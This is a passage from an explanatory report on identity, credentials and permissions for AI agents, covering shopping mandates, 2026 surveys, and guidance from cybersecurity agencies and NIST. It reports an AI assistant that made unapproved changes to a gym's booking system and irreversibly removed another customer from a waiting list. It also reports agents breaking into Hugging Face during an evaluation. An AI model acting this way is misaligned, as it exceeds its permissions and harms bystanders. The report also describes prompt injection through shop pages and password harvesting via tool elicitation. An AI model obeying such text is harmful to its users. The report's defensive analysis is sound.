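| Is this what she wanted? | The order is for one electric kettle | Alice would be happy with this kettle |

A shop on its own can check the spending limit only against the order it receives. If the agent shows the same mandate to a second shop and orders a $55 kettle, both shops will correctly find that their orders are within the limit, but Alice will pay $113 in total. Her bank could detect the reuse because it receives both payments, but only if the payment messages identify the mandate.

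The identity check may also be weak. Soffio (2026) argues in *FIDO's Agentic Commerce Blueprint Is a Major Step Forward* that AP2 and Verifiable Intent leave open how to verify the real identity behind an agent. Soffio's employer, Prove, sells identity checks, but FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, also calls the question unresolved in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

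Alice has to trust the shop, too. A dishonest shop could put text on its product page that persuades the agent to choose a $59 kettle over an equally good one for $35. The mandate caps her loss, but it also makes the purchase look properly authorised.

Even so, the shop would have much better evidence than a password login provides. If Alice denied placing the order, the shop could produce the agent's signed request and her signed mandate, and an investigator could check whether the order exceeded the mandate.

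The shop may also use its own agent to answer enquiries. The shop then has to decide which outside agents may contact its agent and what they may ask it to do. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system called SAGA that treats these as separate permissions. The shop could let any agent with a valid signature ask about kettles, but require a mandate for each order. Refusing contact from agents without a valid signature would also keep any instructions planted in their messages away from the shop's model.

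### Tracking, exclusion and control

South argues that recognising agents can help keep the web open. Agents that operate websites through a browser bypass the controls that companies put on their programming interfaces. If a site can identify these agents, it can slow down or block the one that causes trouble. Otherwise, it may put up barriers against everyone.

The same signature also makes it easy to turn agents away. A shop could refuse agents that compare prices, or admit only those whose vendors pay it. Meunier and Major leave these decisions to the site. In October 2026, Proof, another seller of identity checks, reported that the banks RBC, TD, BMO and JPMorgan were blocking AI agents. A bank may have good reasons to block agents, but doing so also gives customers a reason to share their passwords with them.

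Signature-based recognition may disadvantage small developers most. Web Bot Auth doesn't stop the operator of a blocked agent from setting up a new address, so a list of banned agents gives a site little protection. A list of approved agents works better, but sites will probably fill it with companies they have heard of. A student can publish a key as easily as Google can, but sites have no past record by which to judge the student's address. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is automated or hiding something. Sites may still become suspicious of unsigned requests once the large vendors sign all of theirs.

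Some of the companies writing the rules also have a stake in them. The FIDO Alliance lists CVS Health, Google and OpenAI as chairs of its agent group, and Visa and Mastercard as chairs of its payments group. Open specifications limit these companies' power, because competitors can implement them too. South warns that without such specifications, each vendor would build its own identity system, leaving services with many separate integrations, each with different weaknesses. But a specification doesn't determine whose credentials shops will accept. If most shops accepted credentials from only three issuers, each issuer could shut an agent out of many shops by withdrawing one credential. Decentralised identifiers don't solve this, since Alice can keep her identifier and still lose the credential that made it useful.

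How easily websites can track Alice depends on whom her agent's key represents. If all the vendor's customers share one key, a shop can't use it to recognise her, but it also can't block one abusive customer without blocking the rest. If her agent has its own permanent key, the shop can block that agent alone, but websites can compare records and track it across sites. Meunier and Major therefore advise against tying keys to individual people.

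SpruceID's comment mentions two techniques that reduce the exposure. With pairwise identifiers, the agent uses a different name at each service, so two services can't match their records by name. With selective disclosure, a credential can show that Alice is old enough to buy wine without revealing her date of birth. If each shop asks the issuer whether her credential is still valid, the issuer learns where she shops. A shop can avoid this by downloading a status list that covers many credentials and looking up hers itself.

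None of this protects her much when her agent buys the kettle, because the shop needs her address to deliver it. It matters far more when the agent is only reading, for example, articles about an illness. A site could reasonably require a mandate before taking an order, but nothing that identifies a person when an agent is only reading a public page.

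## How are agents given access in practice, and what has gone wrong?

A company can give each agent it runs its own name, key and permissions. Four surveys from 2026 examined whether companies do this. One found credential sharing at 69% of organisations and another at 3%, so the results depend heavily on the questions used.

### What companies say about their agents' identities

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, gives the most detail. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January. One question was how their organisation typically represents an agent's identity when the agent performs an action:

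| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174%, so many organisations use more than one method. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Some of the report's claims go further than its data. One heading says that most AI agents don't operate as distinct identities, but the survey counted organisations, not agents. The summary says that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" an agent's actions from a person's. In the detailed results, 32% could distinguish them "very clearly", and the 68% is all the rest, which may include organisations that can usually tell the difference.

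The other three surveys were of different groups:

- For VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, the technology news site surveyed 107 organisations with more than 100 employees in June.
- Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports on 202 technology and security leaders. The research firm EMA surveyed them for Cequence Security, which sells security software for agents.
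- Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports on nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Postman, which ran the survey, sells tools for building APIs, the interfaces through which programs call a service.

| Survey | Each agent has its own identity | Agents share or borrow credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Baron | 36%, as one of several possible answers | 43% use a shared account, 31% a person's identity |
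| VentureBeat | 32% | 69%, for at least some agents |
| Mascellino | 54.5%, under a rule the company enforces | 3% |
| Pogorelec | About a third | Three in ten use the same credentials as any other program |

The surveys' wording probably explains much of the gap between 69% and 3%. VentureBeat counted every organisation in which any agents share credentials. EMA's answers were about rules, and another 32.2% of its respondents said their company requires unique identities but doesn't enforce this consistently. If one agent at a company follows such a rule but another uses a shared key, VentureBeat would count the company among the 69%, while EMA would probably record an inconsistently enforced rule.

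The respondents may also know more about their company's rules than about its agents. Postman's researchers warn that executives' answers may not match what their teams do every day. In VentureBeat's survey, about 34 organisations said that every agent had its own identity, but only 22 of them appear in a later comparison as having no credential sharing. The other 12 or so seem to have contradicted themselves by also reporting shared credentials.

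VentureBeat describes its sample as self-selected, so even its clearest figures are only a rough guide. Still, in three of the four surveys, about a third of organisations give agents their own identities.

### How agents get more access than they need

Baron also reports how organisations typically decide what an agent may access. A quarter use predefined rules or automation logic, 23% use the permissions of the person making the request, and 18% use the agent's own permissions. Another 11% use a shared account, and 16% of respondents didn't know.

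If the requester's permissions are the only limit, an assistant that is summarising issues can also delete any repository that Alice can delete.

In the same survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their own agents didn't have too much. The difference may arise because people think the problem mostly affects other companies. But only 32.7% of EMA's respondents said they set up agents with least privilege, the step that would best justify their confidence, so at least 61% were confident without taking that step.

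Setting up authentication properly for an agent takes much longer than copying an existing key. Baron asked how long it takes to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent. Of all respondents, 17% said less than a day, 23% said one to three days, 27% said longer and 32% didn't know.

Good organisation doesn't necessarily stop agents from sharing credentials. Postman found that companies that design an API before the software around it were more likely than others to keep a list of their agents, name an owner for each and give each one an identity. But 43.2% of these companies also let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that don't design the API first at all. Pogorelec points out that the API-first companies run many more agents, which gives them more opportunities to take shortcuts.

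Companies are also poor at removing access. Only 9% of Postman's respondents had a process for retiring an agent, although only a quarter had agents calling their APIs in production, so some may have had nothing to retire. More worryingly, EMA found that about 30% of agent pilots had stopped, either indefinitely or for good, and that many of those agents had been given credentials and access to live systems but were never cleaned up. Their keys may still work long after people have stopped monitoring them.

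Companies also disagree about who should answer for an agent's mistakes. In Baron's results, 28% hold security or IT teams responsible, 25% developers, and 18% the business or product owner. Only 6% hold the user who started the agent responsible, which is roughly the approach AEGIS recommended to NIST.

### Do shared credentials cause incidents?

Most respondents to two of the surveys reported problems with agents. In EMA's survey, 65% had seen agents act outside their intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation. In VentureBeat's, 18% reported a confirmed security incident and another 36% a near-miss. EMA's category seems broader, since an agent can exceed its scope without causing a security incident.

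VentureBeat then compared organisations by how they identify agents:

| Credentials | Organisations | Incident or near-miss in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all agents share them | 74 | 47 (63.5%) |
| Every agent has its own scoped identity | 22 | 9 (40.9%) |

The difference of 23 percentage points is weak evidence because the second group is so small. If three more of its members had reported an incident, the difference would have been nine points. A standard estimate of sampling error gives a range from about zero to 46 points, but that estimate assumes a random sample, and this sample was not random.

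Organisation size may also explain some of the difference. The rate was 63% among organisations with more than 1,000 employees and 49% among smaller ones. A company with 200 agents has more chances than one with five to share a key and to have an accident. VentureBeat treats the result as an association, not proof of a cause.

If separate identities do reduce the number of incidents, the main reason is probably that they let a company give each agent narrower permissions.

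Giving an agent its own identity also helps during an incident. When companies need to cut off an agent, 49% disable its identity, 49% revoke its active tokens and 42% shut down the machine it runs on, according to Baron. (Respondents could choose several answers.) If the agent uses a shared service account, disabling that account also stops every other program that depends on it, which gives an administrator a reason to hesitate.

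Only 32.2% of EMA's survey respondents could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. An agent that performs two operations a second can perform 7,200 in an hour. Just over 46% also couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days.

### A place on a waiting list

A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and it made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it couldn't undo the removal. ABC News reported the incident on 10 August 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, commented on it the next day.

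The most useful control would have depended on the assistant's access. If it was using an ordinary member's account, the booking system let members do things that only staff should be able to do. The gym would have needed to fix the checks on its own server, and a separate identity for the assistant would have done little to prevent the problem. If the assistant had a staff login or an administrator's key, a credential limited to the user's own bookings would have protected the other customer.

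In either case, the system could have required approval for any change to another person's booking. A log would not have prevented the removal, but staff could have used it to restore the customer's place.

The Australian Signals Directorate treats the case as an example of an agent finding a shortcut to its goal. The agent took the shortcut in response to a request for a gym class, without a planted instruction like the one in the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub.

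Agents have also entered systems without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the evaluation organisation METR.

### What six cybersecurity agencies advise

The Australian agency connected the gym incident to guidance it had written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

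Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explains the risks through invented scenarios. Three of them are about permissions:

| Agent | What it can reach | What goes wrong | Advice that would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Financial systems, email and contracts | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments | Narrow permissions, and human approval for high-impact actions |
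| Customer support agent | Account information and account management | An attacker exploits permission decisions that the system saved at start-up | A new permission check for each request |
| Update agent | Files on company devices | An insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both | No write access to logs, and human review before anyone deletes them |

In the last scenario, the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, so a check on the requester's own permissions would have stopped the deletion without anyone having to review it.

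The agencies want every agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. A company should keep a registry of its agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Credentials should expire when the job is finished. An agent should get extra permissions only for the part of a task that needs them, and it must not be able to change its own permissions.

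Most of this applies existing security practice to agents. The agencies recommend managing agents within a company's existing cybersecurity framework, so they are closer to Kasselman and colleagues than to people who want an entirely new system. But the agencies also say that rules designed for human users don't always work well for agents.

Mutual TLS alone can't prove to an outsider that an agent sent a particular request, although the agencies recommend it for all calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation". The agent's signature covers only the connection setup. Both sides then protect the requests with keys they share, so the server could have produced the same data itself. To provide that proof, the agent would have to sign the request, and the agencies do recommend signed commands elsewhere in the document.

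The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Many companies already go beyond this. In Baron's survey, half of the respondents used agents for security or monitoring, 44% for work with cloud infrastructure, and 35% in the systems that build and release software. These companies would have to withdraw some agents to follow the advice, and the agencies don't quantify the harm that doing so would prevent.

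### Tested advice and expert judgement

The guidance lists well over a hundred recommended practices without ranking them by evidence. Experiments support some of them much better than others.

| Advice | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions to the task | Progent's rules stopped most attacks in two benchmarks | Good, but from simulated tasks |
| Use credentials that expire | A stolen credential stops working sooner | Certain for late discovery, but nobody has measured the harm avoided |
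| Give each agent its own identity | Fewer incidents among 22 organisations in VentureBeat's survey | Weak for preventing incidents, though the benefit for tracing them is clear |
| Ask a person before high-impact actions | Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command | Good evidence that approval often fails when people see many prompts |
| Have several agents approve moderately risky actions | The agencies cite none | Judgement |
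| Lower an agent's trust score after unusual behaviour | The agencies cite none | Judgement |

Human approval is the hardest of these to assess. The agencies want it for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as system resets, deleting critical records and network egress (data leaving the network). Resets are rare enough for someone to consider each one carefully, but a busy agent may send data out hundreds of times a day, too often for careful approval.

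In their post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo warn about this and compare it to an attack in which criminals send repeated login notifications to someone's phone until the person taps "approve". The two pieces of advice are compatible if a company uses rules to allow or block routine transfers and requires approval only for unusual ones. The agencies' advice allows this, because they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

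Fisher and Galluzzo mention another danger of asking people for input. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. This helps when a request is unclear, but somebody could also use it to ask for a password, and the agent could then impersonate the user. The protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but the warning doesn't prevent a malicious tool from requesting it.

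Requiring approval from several agents has the same weakness as dividing a sensitive job among them, because one misleading document may fool every agent that runs on the same model. The agencies don't specify that those agents should use different models or independent evidence.

The agencies write that small differences in wording can change evaluation results, and that gaps in current testing make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They therefore advise companies to start with low-risk tasks, expand access gradually and prefer actions they can reverse. This advice is a judgement, but a reasonable one when nobody can measure the risk well. At the gym, an undo function would have solved the problem even if every other precaution had failed.

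### NIST's project

The six agencies set goals for companies, and NIST has been asking how to meet them. In February 2026, three months before the joint guidance, Booth and colleagues asked the public what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to keep tamper-proof records of its actions and intent.

One of their questions is about data that becomes sensitive only in combination. Suppose Alice is allowed to read a list of office visits and a list of companies that her employer is thinking of buying. An agent that compares the two might work out which company her employer is about to buy. Both permissions are correct, but it isn't obvious that Alice should see the answer.

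Booth and colleagues propose to build working examples in a laboratory from commercially available products and publish a practice guide describing them. They suggest three possible uses: everyday office work, security analysis, and software development and deployment. The last two are hard to call low-risk, and the paper notes that giving agents security data carries elevated risk. NIST therefore seems to expect companies to use agents for work that the six agencies would currently rule out.

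The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. The description still calls the laboratory project "planned".

NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the February paper used "AI".) NIST has published a summary of the responses on a new online resource hub and now accepts comments continuously instead of by a deadline. The problems that Fisher and Galluzzo drew from the responses, such as shared credentials and long-lived keys, are mostly familiar from older systems.

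NIST received similar views through a separate request for information about securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation as supporters of unique, verifiable credentials for agents, limited authorization and revocation at machine speed. It also found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but don't yet cover everything agents need. This agreement makes companies more likely to adopt a standard based on these measures. It is weaker evidence that the measures work, since some of these companies sell them.

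The laboratory examples could provide better evidence on whether products from different vendors can carry an agent's identity and limits from one system to the next. To find out whether the design reduces harm, researchers would also have to count incidents at companies before and after they adopt it, and account for how many agents each company runs.
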